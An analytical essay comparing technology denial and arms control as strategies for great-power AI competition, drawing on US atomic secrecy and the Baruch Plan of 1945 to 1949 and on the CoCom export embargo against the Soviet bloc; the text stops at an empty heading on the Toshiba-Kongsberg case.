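# Arms control and technology denial as strategies for AI competition between great powers

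## The two strategies and what each one needs

A state can respond to a rival's progress in a militarily relevant technology through technology denial, which means blocking the rival from getting the technology or something needed to make it, or through arms control, in which both states agree to limits that bind them both. Governments used both strategies long before applying them to artificial intelligence (AI). The United States now practises denial by restricting sales of AI chips to China, and draft arms control treaties such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit large-scale training of AI models and require monitoring of the chips capable of it.

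Technology denial means keeping a technology from a rival, without the rival's consent, through export controls, secrecy or other limits on access. The lack of consent distinguishes denial from a treaty in which a state agrees to go without something. An export control is a law that requires a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or users. Secrecy limits access to knowledge that nobody offers for sale.

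The usual definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. In a sentence that Jervis quotes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, they say its essence is recognising a common interest and the possibility of "cooperation even between potential enemies with respect to their military establishments". A companion passage, reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), describes that common interest: both sides want to avoid a war that neither chose, to hold down the cost and risk of the competition, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway. For AI, the definition has to extend beyond military establishments to dangerous technologies in general and how states use them, since a commercial company may well train the model that worries both governments.

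Arms control doesn't require goodwill, or even fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control* acknowledges that by some measures the level of armament may not fall at all. According to Jervis, the field's fundamental postulate is that hostile states almost always share important interests in military policy, because both can lose a war between them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage as a purpose of negotiation alongside disarmament and stability, so a government may also accept a limit on itself because it expects the same limit to constrain its rival more.

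### How denial works

Denial requires an input that the rival needs but lacks. The best candidate is a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers make and that the rival cannot soon replace. A state that restricts exports of something the rival already makes at home or does not need loses sales without slowing the rival.

Next, the suppliers have to agree to withhold the technology. If three countries make a machine and two refuse to sell it, the third picks up their customers and the rival still gets the machine. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) points out that the more widely a technology has spread, the more parties must join. Many of those parties are now private firms, which may object to losing revenue. Officials must then enforce the controls by checking who the buyer really is, watching for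 resale through other countries and guarding against theft.

Finally, the rival must be slow to find a substitute. Gallagher and colleagues tie this to how hard the technology is to make. If production requires expensive facilities and skills learned only on the job, a state with all the raw materials may still take many years to develop a substitute.

If all of this holds, denial delays the rival for as long as its quickest workaround takes. Suppose a country would need eight years to build a machine of its own but could set up an adequate smuggling route in two. Denial would then delay it by about two years. Denial also gives the rival's own firms a protected home market and its government a reason to fund them. Gallagher and colleagues reviewed efforts after the Cold War to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They found that denial slowed determined states but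 rarely stopped them, and that it spurred development at home. A great power with a large industrial base would presumably be at least as able as those states to develop substitutes.

The length of the delay also depends on how much the follower learns from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for AI. Catch-up time is how long a follower needs to reach the point where the leader now stands, and in the model the follower's progress each month has two parts:

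follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

Here δ (delta) is the share of the gap that closes each month because knowledge leaks from the leader to the follower. In Gan's hypothetical example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from leakage. Even if the leader stopped making progress, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. The equation shows two ways that denial can lengthen catch-up time. Withholding chips slows the follower's own research, and secrecy lowers δ. A state that uses only one of these measures leaves the follower's other source of progress intact.

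The time gained through denial is valuable only if the denying state uses it to extend its lead, prepare defences, or negotiate while it is still ahead.

### How arms control works

Arms control starts from a danger that both sides would make sacrifices to reduce. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that extreme shared risks, such as AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build or that escapes human control, can lead even rival powers to cooperate. Neither side will want to restrain itself alone, because it may fall behind without removing the danger.

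It is open to dispute how far the shared danger can support an agreement. War on the Rocks notes that some strategic arms agreements rested partly on each side accepting parity and its own vulnerability, and that an AI race may offer no such basis because the winner might gain a durable monopoly. A government that expects to win outright, and thinks the prize worth the risk, has little reason to sign. Jervis raises a related difficulty about intentions, which is that the early theory treated the two sides as interchangeable. If one side is highly aggressive, the two still have some common interest, but in many areas good military policy will no longer be good arms control.

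The parties then need limits that both can accept. Donald Brennan, one of the theory's founders, wrote in a passage that Arms Control Wonk reprints that the controls should remove more hazard than they introduce. A limit that keeps one side permanently weaker fails this test from that side's point of view, and so does one whose inspections expose all of a country's secrets.

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. For AI, Baker and colleagues write that inspectors would have to confirm both that a state's declared computing is what the state claims it is and that there is no large undeclared computing elsewhere. The second task is harder to finish because inspectors can't visit a site that nobody has found. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that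 it endangers the inspected state. For example, an inspector who confirms the number of missiles in a shed also learns the shed's location.

Seeing a violation is useless without a response. A breakout is a move, secret or open, beyond agreed limits, made to gain an advantage before others can respond. Say that a successful breakout is worth G to the cheater, and that discovery in time costs it L, because the other side restarts its own programme and the benefits of the agreement end. If p is the chance of discovery in time, cheating does not pay so long as

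p × L ≥ (1 − p) × G

If the prize is three times the penalty, p must be at least 75%. Detecting the violation in time matters most here, because finding it a month after it has become decisive is of no use.

Gan applies this to two AI powers that agree to pause, and finds that they can sustain the pause if the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either gains from cooperating. In the model, compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models) doubles every six months even while both sides keep to the pause. The time a cheating follower would need to reach the leader's frozen position therefore falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months two years later. The same agreement needs more monitoring every year, and the monitoring may eventually cost more than the pause is worth. The result depends on payoffs that Gan assumed, but the need for monitoring would plausibly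 grow for any technology whose inputs keep accumulating during a freeze.

If every condition is met, arms control restrains both sides, which denial cannot do, but the state must accept limits on itself. Political timing matters even where the benefits look large. Vaynman finds that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements between adversaries possible.

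### Dual use

Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so the label "dual-use" alone is not very informative. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) instead compares technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. When distinguishability is low, inspectors must look more closely to catch a violation, and if integration is also high, that closer inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

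Battleships are widely integrated but easy to tell from cargo ships, so states can limit them and monitor compliance from a distance. Plants that enrich uranium for power stations look much like plants that enrich it for bombs, but nuclear technology is confined to a few isolated sites, so states can let inspectors in without exposing the rest of their forces. Arms control is difficult when a technology is widely integrated and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone. They examined 24 weapon technologies and found that states failed to reach agreements on almost every one in that zone.

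They expect AI to fall into the same category. Military and civilian models would differ only in code and weights that no state wants to show, and both would spread through hundreds of other systems. This forecast deserves some caution because their data set leaves out components and enabling technologies such as microprocessors, and they discuss AI only in the conclusion, as an extension of the theory. To get around the problem, they suggest limiting what states do with a technology instead of who has it, but a violation would then become apparent only after the damage was done.

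Dual use also makes denial harder. A large civilian market gives sellers a reason to resist controls and smugglers a reason to evade them, and every control blocks some harmless buyers.

### What a state could withhold or limit in AI

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, depends on a few inputs that differ greatly in how well they suit either strategy.

- **Chips.** Inspectors can count them, and a chip that one developer is using is not available to another.
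- **Chip-making equipment.** The machines are fewer than the chips and no easier to copy; a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines on which the most advanced chips rely.
- **Algorithms.** These are the methods by which models learn, and once someone publishes one, anybody can copy it and nobody can call it back.
- **Data.** A developer can keep a data set private, but copying one costs next to nothing.
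- **Model weights.** The weights are the numbers learned in training, stored as files, and whoever copies them and has enough chips can run the model.
- **Skilled people.** No one can copy an experienced researcher, but people change employers and countries, and a headcount is a poor measure of talent.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rates most of these on four properties. One is whether the thing is "excludable", meaning that its owner can keep others from using it.

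| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute ranks highest in every column, which explains why both export controls and treaty proposals focus on chips. Gallagher and colleagues were more pessimistic about AI in 2023, judging that the most powerful interested parties would regard controls on it as neither feasible nor desirable, and that attempts to deny a technology made almost entirely of software are likely to fail. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Gallagher and colleagues were considering AI as software, while chip controls target the hardware that frontier developers also need.

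Counting chips does not show how they are used, though. The same data centre can serve customers one day and train a new model the next, so a limit on use needs far more intrusive checks than a limit on the number of chips. *Computing Power* also warns that chips would be harder to track if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

### Combinations, third parties and the questions for each case

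A state can pursue both strategies at once. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, observe that export controls concentrate computing in fewer countries, so a verification scheme needs fewer governments to take part. They add that a strong enough American lead, protected by chip controls and tight security around model weights, might make an international agreement unnecessary for a while. The two strategies also interact in Gan's model, where a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from a breakout takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

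A great power may also deny technology to states or groups other than its main rival. Gallagher and colleagues use the phrase "suppliers against seekers" for arrangements in which the states that have a dangerous technology coordinate to keep it from those that want it. Two great powers can do this together while competing hard with each other. Non-proliferation, which means preventing a technology from spreading to states or groups that do not have it, often combines the two strategies, because the suppliers cooperate with each other and deny the technology to everyone else. If the states that go without the technology have agreed to do so, and accept inspection in return for some benefit, the arrangement counts as arms control.

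Five questions make it possible to compare cases as different as an embargo and a missile treaty.

1. What did the state withhold, or what did the parties limit? A ban on finished weapons and a ban on the machines that make them can have very different effects.
2. Who had to cooperate? The answer may be one laboratory, a dozen allied governments or the rival itself.
3. How did anyone find breaches? A clean record can mean that everyone complied or that nobody was able to look.
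4. How long did the measure hold? For denial, the fair comparison is with the date at which the rival would have had the technology anyway, and historians can only estimate that. A treaty can stay in force on paper for years after a party has begun to cheat.
5. What did it cost? Lost trade and inspection budgets are the visible part. Denial may also have pushed the rival to build its own industry, and a treaty may have kept its members from something they later needed.

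## Atomic secrecy and the failed plan for international control, 1945 to 1949

When the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, no other country could make an atomic bomb. Over the next four years the American government tried to keep the Soviet Union from getting the knowledge and uranium needed to build one. In 1946 it also offered the Soviet Union an agreement to place atomic energy under an international authority. The talks had failed by early 1947, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949.

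### Estimates of how long the monopoly would last

Even before the public knew the atomic bomb existed, some of the scientists working on it doubted that the US monopoly would last. In June 1945, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) sent *The Franck Report* to the US government from the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. They considered three ways for the United States to stay safe without an international agreement, and expected all three to fail.

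Secrecy would fail because the basic physics was common knowledge. Soviet physicists had understood its implications by 1940 and could repeat the American work within a few years, and in peacetime the project's scientists would leave for universities and continue related work there. Buying up uranium would fail because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and probably had large deposits. Building more bombs than anyone else would not prevent a surprise attack, and might even tempt a rival that feared being outgunned to launch one.

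The Franck Report estimated that other nations would need three or four years after the first demonstration of the bomb to overcome the American head start, and 8 to 10 years to draw level. It also argued that if an international agreement was hopeless, the United States should delay showing the weapon to anyone, because rivals would then have to decide whether to spend heavily on something that might not work. The United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks after the report, and every country then knew that a bomb was possible.

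Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, had made a similar estimate in September 1944. They gave the American and British lead no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, spoke of up to twenty years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces Groves's confidence to his beliefs that the Soviet Union had only poor ore and that its industry was too backward to exploit it. In a 1948 magazine article, he compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

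Estimates by American intelligence agencies fell between these two. A 1948 estimate, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviets tested a bomb almost four years before the second date. US aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the test within days, but the news did not reach everyone who needed it. The National Security Archive recounts that Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) analysts issued a paper repeating the 1953 date about three weeks after the test, and three days before President Truman announced it.

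Part of the error arose because American analysts judged the whole Soviet programme by the part they could see. They had good evidence that the Soviet Union was producing heavy water, which some reactors use. In a joint estimate held by the National Security Archive, they calculated that if the programme relied only on heavy-water reactors, it could not produce a bomb before mid-1951. But the plutonium for the first Soviet test came from a different kind of reactor, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

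Franck, Bush and Conant knew less about the Soviet Union than the intelligence agencies did later, but their forecasts were closer because they assumed that competent physicists backed by a determined government would need about as long as the Americans had. Franck's longer forecast is harder to judge. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1955, ten years after Hiroshima and three years after the United States, but took much longer to match the American stockpile.

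Secrecy also helped the worst estimate prevail inside the government. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the rules keeping each part of the Manhattan Project ignorant of the others stifled Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard when they disagreed with Groves about Soviet ore. Groves could tell critics that they had not seen the secret evidence, and by early 1946 he had convinced Truman that the monopoly would last a long time. The same rules hampered military planners, whose war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs when the country would have about seven at the end of that year.

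### Withholding knowledge

The legal basis for secrecy was the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. It created a category of "restricted data" that covered making atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, and using that material for power. This information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even if no official had classified it. The Act set penalties up to death for passing it on with intent to harm the United States. It also stopped exchanges with foreign governments, including allies, until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards were working.

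A year earlier, the government had itself published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It came out on 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima. Groves backed publication, partly to justify the money he had spent and partly to make clear what project members could and could not discuss. He thought the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies, and that it helped the Soviet project in early 1946.

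Smyth's account showed how large the effort had been and which approaches had been worth pursuing, and his omissions suggested which had not. This information can save a follower a lot of money, since a first attempt spends much of its money on methods that fail. In the second edition, Groves also removed a reference to an unexpected problem at the Hanford reactors, but Soviet readers compared the editions and noticed the cut.

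Spies supplied much more detail. The best known is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the Manhattan Project with the British team and passed its secrets to Soviet intelligence. Historians, including David Holloway (*Stalin and the Bomb*), generally estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project one or two years. The estimate can't be exact because it depends on judging how long the project would have taken without spies.

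Even so, it gives a rough upper limit on what better security could have achieved. Without the spies, the Soviet Union would probably have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, five or six years after Hiroshima and far sooner than the twenty years Groves had estimated.

Stolen documents did not provide reactors, refined uranium or people who could run the plants, so the Soviet Union had to supply these itself. In 1946 the project was struggling with its first experimental reactor and with the large-scale separation of uranium. According to the American estimate of 1948, the lack of progress seriously disturbed the Soviet leadership in the summer of 1947. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite believes that the programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one, although the Soviet economy was much smaller and the war had wrecked a good part of it. Groves was right that the Soviet Union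 was poorer and less industrialised, but he underestimated how much of its economy Stalin would commit to a single project.

### Withholding uranium

The American and British governments also tried to corner the supply of uranium to slow the Soviet Union's atomic work. In 1944 they formed the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves, to buy rights to uranium and thorium ore around the world. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Manhattan Project hid its spending on ore from Congress by moving tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account. The Belgian government granted the Trust exclusive rights to the ore in the Belgian Congo, which was the richest then known.

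By the end of 1945, uranium looked like a nearly perfect chokepoint. That December, Groves reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* that the Trust's members and partners controlled 97% of uranium output from the countries then producing it. The British Empire held 60% of the large lower-grade deposits that could soon be developed commercially, in South Africa, and Sweden had the other 40%.

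Both figures were poor measures of how much uranium other governments could obtain. Uranium had few uses before the war, so some countries had never had a reason to look for it, and current output was a poor guide to their deposits. Counting only ore that could be mined commercially was also misleading, because a government that wants a bomb badly enough will mine at a loss. Other governments were also beginning to recognise uranium's value. In committee minutes published by the Office of the Historian, Groves warned his British and American colleagues of a worldwide trend towards nationalising uranium.

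A shortage of uranium ore held the Soviet project back at first. In 1945 Soviet teams eased it by finding more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in occupied Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, later said this had saved about a year. More uranium then came from mines in Czechoslovakia and East Germany and from deposits in Soviet Central Asia. The Franck Report had pointed out in June 1945 that the Czech mines were outside Western control.

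The Trust may have gained the United States some months, but nobody has a firm figure. Its purchases also supplied the American bomb programme, and by 1946 the British and Americans were negotiating over how to share ore that both needed. As a denial strategy, the effort probably did its own side some harm, because Groves's faith in the ore monopoly was a main reason why he, and through him Truman, expected the atomic monopoly to last so long.

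### The plan for international control

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to find a way to control atomic energy internationally. The committee passed the work to consultants, including David Lilienthal, the former head of a large public power agency, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

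The consultants didn't believe that inspectors could police national atomic programmes. A government that ran its own plants could always claim a peaceful purpose, and inspectors would have to prove otherwise. They proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations (UN) should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a weapon. Governments could still operate research facilities and power stations with material from the Authority.

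This arrangement made cheating much easier to recognise. Only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so any such plant in a government's hands was a violation, whatever its stated purpose. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the plan dealt with low distinguishability by removing the legal civilian use that could disguise a military programme.

The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the plants on its territory would know that its rivals could do the same. When Baruch presented the American proposal at the UN, he estimated that a state could have a bomb 12 months after seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The plan offered each side some warning of a breakout and a similar starting point, but it could not make a breakout impossible.

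In return, the United States would lose its atomic monopoly sooner. The consultants admitted this, in a passage reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, but argued that the monopoly would "inevitably disappear" anyway. They also wrongly expected the Authority to distribute "denatured" material that was useless for weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not possible.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier with good standing among conservatives in Congress, to present the proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan and changed the proposal before announcing it on 14 June 1946. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a counterproposal.

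| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority, which also owns all the mines | The Authority, with more mining and refining left to private firms | National governments |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | In the last stage, with no date | Once controls and penalties are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
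| Who punishes violators | Not specified | The UN, with no right of veto | Each state, under its own laws |

Baruch's best-known change was to insist that no veto should protect a state from punishment for breaking the agreement. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto action by the Security Council. The Soviet Union and its friends were a minority at the UN and relied on the veto to avoid being outvoted. American critics, including Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, thought the veto made no difference, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and a veto could not stop the other powers from going to war.

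The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch wanted the Authority to begin with a survey of uranium resources, including those in the Soviet Union, while the United States could go on making bombs until the controls were working. Gromyko's proposal reversed the order. The United States would first destroy its bombs in exchange for a promise, and the means of checking would be left for later. One objection in the press was that the proposal banned atomic weapons without any system of inspection unless the Security Council approved one (*Soviet's Proposal*, Otago Daily Times, 1946).

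### Why the talks failed

On 30 December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council. Historians disagree about whether any American offer could have succeeded.

On one reading, Stalin would have refused any plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. The Soviet position later softened in public. In November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, cabled Stalin that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for saying nothing about international control, and suggested adding a call for inspection bodies. Stalin agreed within two days. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet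 Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on these cables, cautions that they do not show that either man wanted an agreement or thought one possible. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

On the other reading, the plan's terms mattered more. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained in July 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its atomic progress and American ignorance of its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose both its progress and its uranium before the United States gave up anything. If the process had stopped after the survey, the United States would have kept its bombs and gained a map of Soviet mines, which would also have served as a list of targets. Even if every stage had gone to plan, only the United States would have had experience of building a bomb,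 because the Soviet Union would have stopped before building one.

The American negotiators didn't try very hard to reach an agreement either. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch and his associates preferred no deal to a weaker one, because they expected the United States to dominate in atomic weapons for decades without an agreement. That expectation came largely from Groves. If they had foreseen a Soviet bomb in 1949, they would have had a stronger reason to compromise in 1946.

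The evidence of Stalin's determination is strong, but the United States never offered to disarm early, so we don't know how he would have responded to such an offer. Gromyko gave a second reason in the same recollection, which was that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. A more balanced schedule might have tested that belief, but it would probably have failed too, because any agreement the Americans could trust required foreigners on Soviet territory. The satellites that later allowed the two countries to check treaties from a distance did not yet exist. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks had so many separate causes of failure that removing one or two would not have saved them.

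After the talks failed, some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly before it ended. Generals including Curtis LeMay favoured using force to stop the Soviet programme, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. War-weariness and moral objections stood in the way, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Americans also held back because they mistakenly believed they had plenty of time.

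### The cost to Britain

American secrecy hurt Britain as well as the Soviet Union. Britain had started a concerted bomb programme before the United States did, then moved its scientists into the Manhattan Project as a junior partner. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. The McMahon Act ended most of that collaboration, and many members of Congress who voted for it did not know about the agreement.

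The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and tested one in October 1952. The McMahon Act forced Britain to repeat expensive work that its own scientists had helped the Americans do, though Britain might have wanted an independent weapon in any case. Talks on restoring cooperation were under way when British police arrested Klaus Fuchs in February 1950, and his confession to spying ended them.

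Congress amended the Act in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, and that July the two governments signed an agreement to resume sharing information on weapons.

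## The CoCom embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

The United States could guard its atomic secrets largely by itself, but machine tools, electronics and computers were harder to withhold because firms in Western Europe and later Japan made them too. In 1949 the United States and its allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which lasted until 1994, to agree on goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, call it the longest single case of high-technology export controls in a geopolitical contest, and they think it broadly worked. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, are much less sure that it did.

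### An informal committee in Paris

CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 without a founding treaty. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s, bringing the total to 17. Lind and Mastanduno explain the informality as a concession to governments that did not want to publicize their discrimination against Soviet trade. Members kept even the control lists secret.

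*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) describes three CoCom lists, covering atomic energy, munitions and dual-use goods. An item could go on the dual-use list because arms makers were its main users, because it contained know-how that would help them significantly, or because the Soviet bloc lacked it and was unlikely to make up the shortage. This last criterion comes close to the idea of a chokepoint.

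CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so a single objection was enough to block a sale. A firm that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government, which could then ask CoCom for an exception. The other members had 18 days to answer and could take two more weeks. But each government could decide alone on items in the less sensitive half of the dual-use list.

Each government also enforced the rules through its own customs officers and police, and CoCom had no way to penalize a government that ignored them. The committee had a permanent staff of about a dozen and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. In 1987 the American licensing office had 488 people and Norway's had six. Neutral countries such as Sweden, Austria and Switzerland did not belong to CoCom, and Soviet buyers routed listed goods through all three.

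The United States added its own pressure with the Battle Act of 1951, which denied American aid to any country that let strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc. It also claimed the right to license the re-export of American products, and of some foreign products containing American parts, from one foreign country to another. No other member claimed this right, and several thought it infringed their sovereignty.

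The veto worked only if a government submitted the sale to CoCom. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. American officials refused at first, because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry, but relented because France was already supplying similar ones. CoCom turned the request down because the French had never admitted to their sales. Cyril Bath, which had followed the rules, lost the sale, and the Soviet Union still had the French presses.

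During the Korean War, the United States led the creation of ChinCom, a separate group that placed extra restrictions on China, known as the "China Differential". Galeev and Sastry write that ChinCom was a punitive response to Chinese intervention in Korea, while CoCom was meant for long-term competition with another superpower. ChinCom merged into CoCom in 1957. Marks recounts in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* that the Nixon administration later dropped the China Differential to widen the split between Beijing and Moscow, and that the Reagan administration let China buy technology at twice the level the Soviet Union had been allowed before it invaded Afghanistan.

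### From products to know-how

During détente, the easing of East-West relations in the 1970s, CoCom members asked for thousands of exceptions to the embargo each year. Many of the requests came from the United States. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings. Lind and Mastanduno think the sale probably improved the guidance of Soviet ballistic missiles.

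A Pentagon task force argued in 1976 that officials were paying too much attention to products. Its report, usually called the Bucy Report, defined technology as the specific know-how needed to design and manufacture something. A country that learns to make computers can keep making them, instead of having only the ones it buys. The task force wanted to concentrate controls on detailed design and manufacturing instructions, "keystone" equipment for making and testing things, and products that came with sophisticated information about how to use them. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, stress that the task force aimed to preserve American lead time and did not expect to stop Soviet progress altogether.

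The Pentagon then drew up an 800-page Militarily Critical Technologies List covering 15 broad areas, and pressed the allies to follow. In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years. The National Academies credit the American campaign of those years with shifting CoCom's emphasis from products towards technology.

The new approach made it harder to decide what to leave off the lists. Officials can often tell whether a particular machine is going to a tractor factory or a tank factory, but the know-how for making machines serves both. The Bucy Report even favoured controls on computers for ordinary commercial use, on the grounds that using them would raise the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology, a rationale that could apply to almost any modern product.

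### What the Soviet Union obtained anyway

In 1963 the KGB, the Soviet security service, created a department called Directorate T to acquire Western equipment and technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents around the world were working on this, including about sixty at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. Western governments learned how the system worked from the Farewell documents, internal papers named after the code name of the Directorate T engineer who supplied them.

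The fullest public account is *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), an unsigned white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The CIA may have written it. Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, sent out a copy and wrote in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that the recipient might find the graphics and style familiar.

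The white paper describes how Soviet weapons designers requested Western technology. Design bureaus in 12 defence industries sent their requests to the Military Industrial Commission, or VPK, its Russian initials. The VPK approved the requests, ranked some by priority and assigned collectors, mostly from the KGB and Soviet military intelligence. One request to the KGB in the 1970s was for technical documents on three models of IBM computer. The VPK set aside about half a billion roubles a year for these purchases, a sum the analysts valued at $1.4 billion. It issued more than 3,500 requests a year in the early 1980s, and the collectors filled about a third of them.

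More than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year used Western material. According to figures from Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, reported in the Los Angeles Times (1985), the material raised the technical level of the work in 66% of the projects and let researchers shorten or skip a stage in 27%. It led to new projects in 5% of cases and changed a project's direction in 2%. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved them five years. Soviet engineers also copied an Intel microprocessor so closely that they reproduced its part number.

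The CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, said in 1982 that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through intelligence services. His figure includes material that intelligence officers collected openly as well as what they stole. Other estimates differ in what they count. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* attributes about 70% of the most significant acquisitions to the KGB and military intelligence. The white paper gives about 90% for the most significant items but also counts the East European services.

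According to the white paper, about 76% of the acquisitions that the Soviets rated most significant had probably been under some form of Western control, such as an export licence or a secrecy classification. Western officials had mostly identified the right things to protect but failed to protect them. The white paper also qualifies the Bucy Report. Most Soviet requests for "technology" were for hardware to copy or to put straight into production, and the analysts concluded that guarding equipment mattered as much as guarding know-how.

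### How much delay

Every estimate of CoCom's effect involves some guesswork, and most of the people who made the estimates also had a stake in the answer.

Maurice Mountain wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He had directed the Pentagon's export control effort, so he was in effect assessing his own programme. In the 1980s the Pentagon used the Farewell documents to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years a decade later. By then its leaders wanted tighter controls, and Weinberger was telling the public that the West was subsidising the Soviet military build-up. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, since Mountain's lead for 1978 is less than half of the Pentagon's for a few years earlier, but they presumably measured different things.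 Neither shows how much of the lead was due to CoCom.

Philip Hanson, an academic who studied Soviet use of Western technology, had less at stake. He concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. Levin and colleagues are more doubtful, reporting that even studies designed to measure the effect of export controls on Soviet technology found no substantial evidence that it was significant.

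The VPK's own results allow a rough check of Mountain's range. The white paper took the unfilled two-thirds of requests as a strong sign that Western controls and security had some effect. But an unfilled request stayed on the list for the following year. If each request had a one-in-three chance of being filled every year, the average wait would be three years, which is within Mountain's range. This only indicates the scale of the delay, because some of the wait would have occurred even with free trade, and some requests probably never succeeded.

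Weinberger claimed that Western technology was advancing Soviet military programmes by several years. The white paper he was presenting is more cautious. It reports savings of two to five years in the research phase of some projects, but adds that the basic time needed to field advanced weapons had stayed about the same. The Soviets seem to have used much of what they acquired to build better weapons rather than to build the same weapons sooner.

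### Toshiba and Kongsberg

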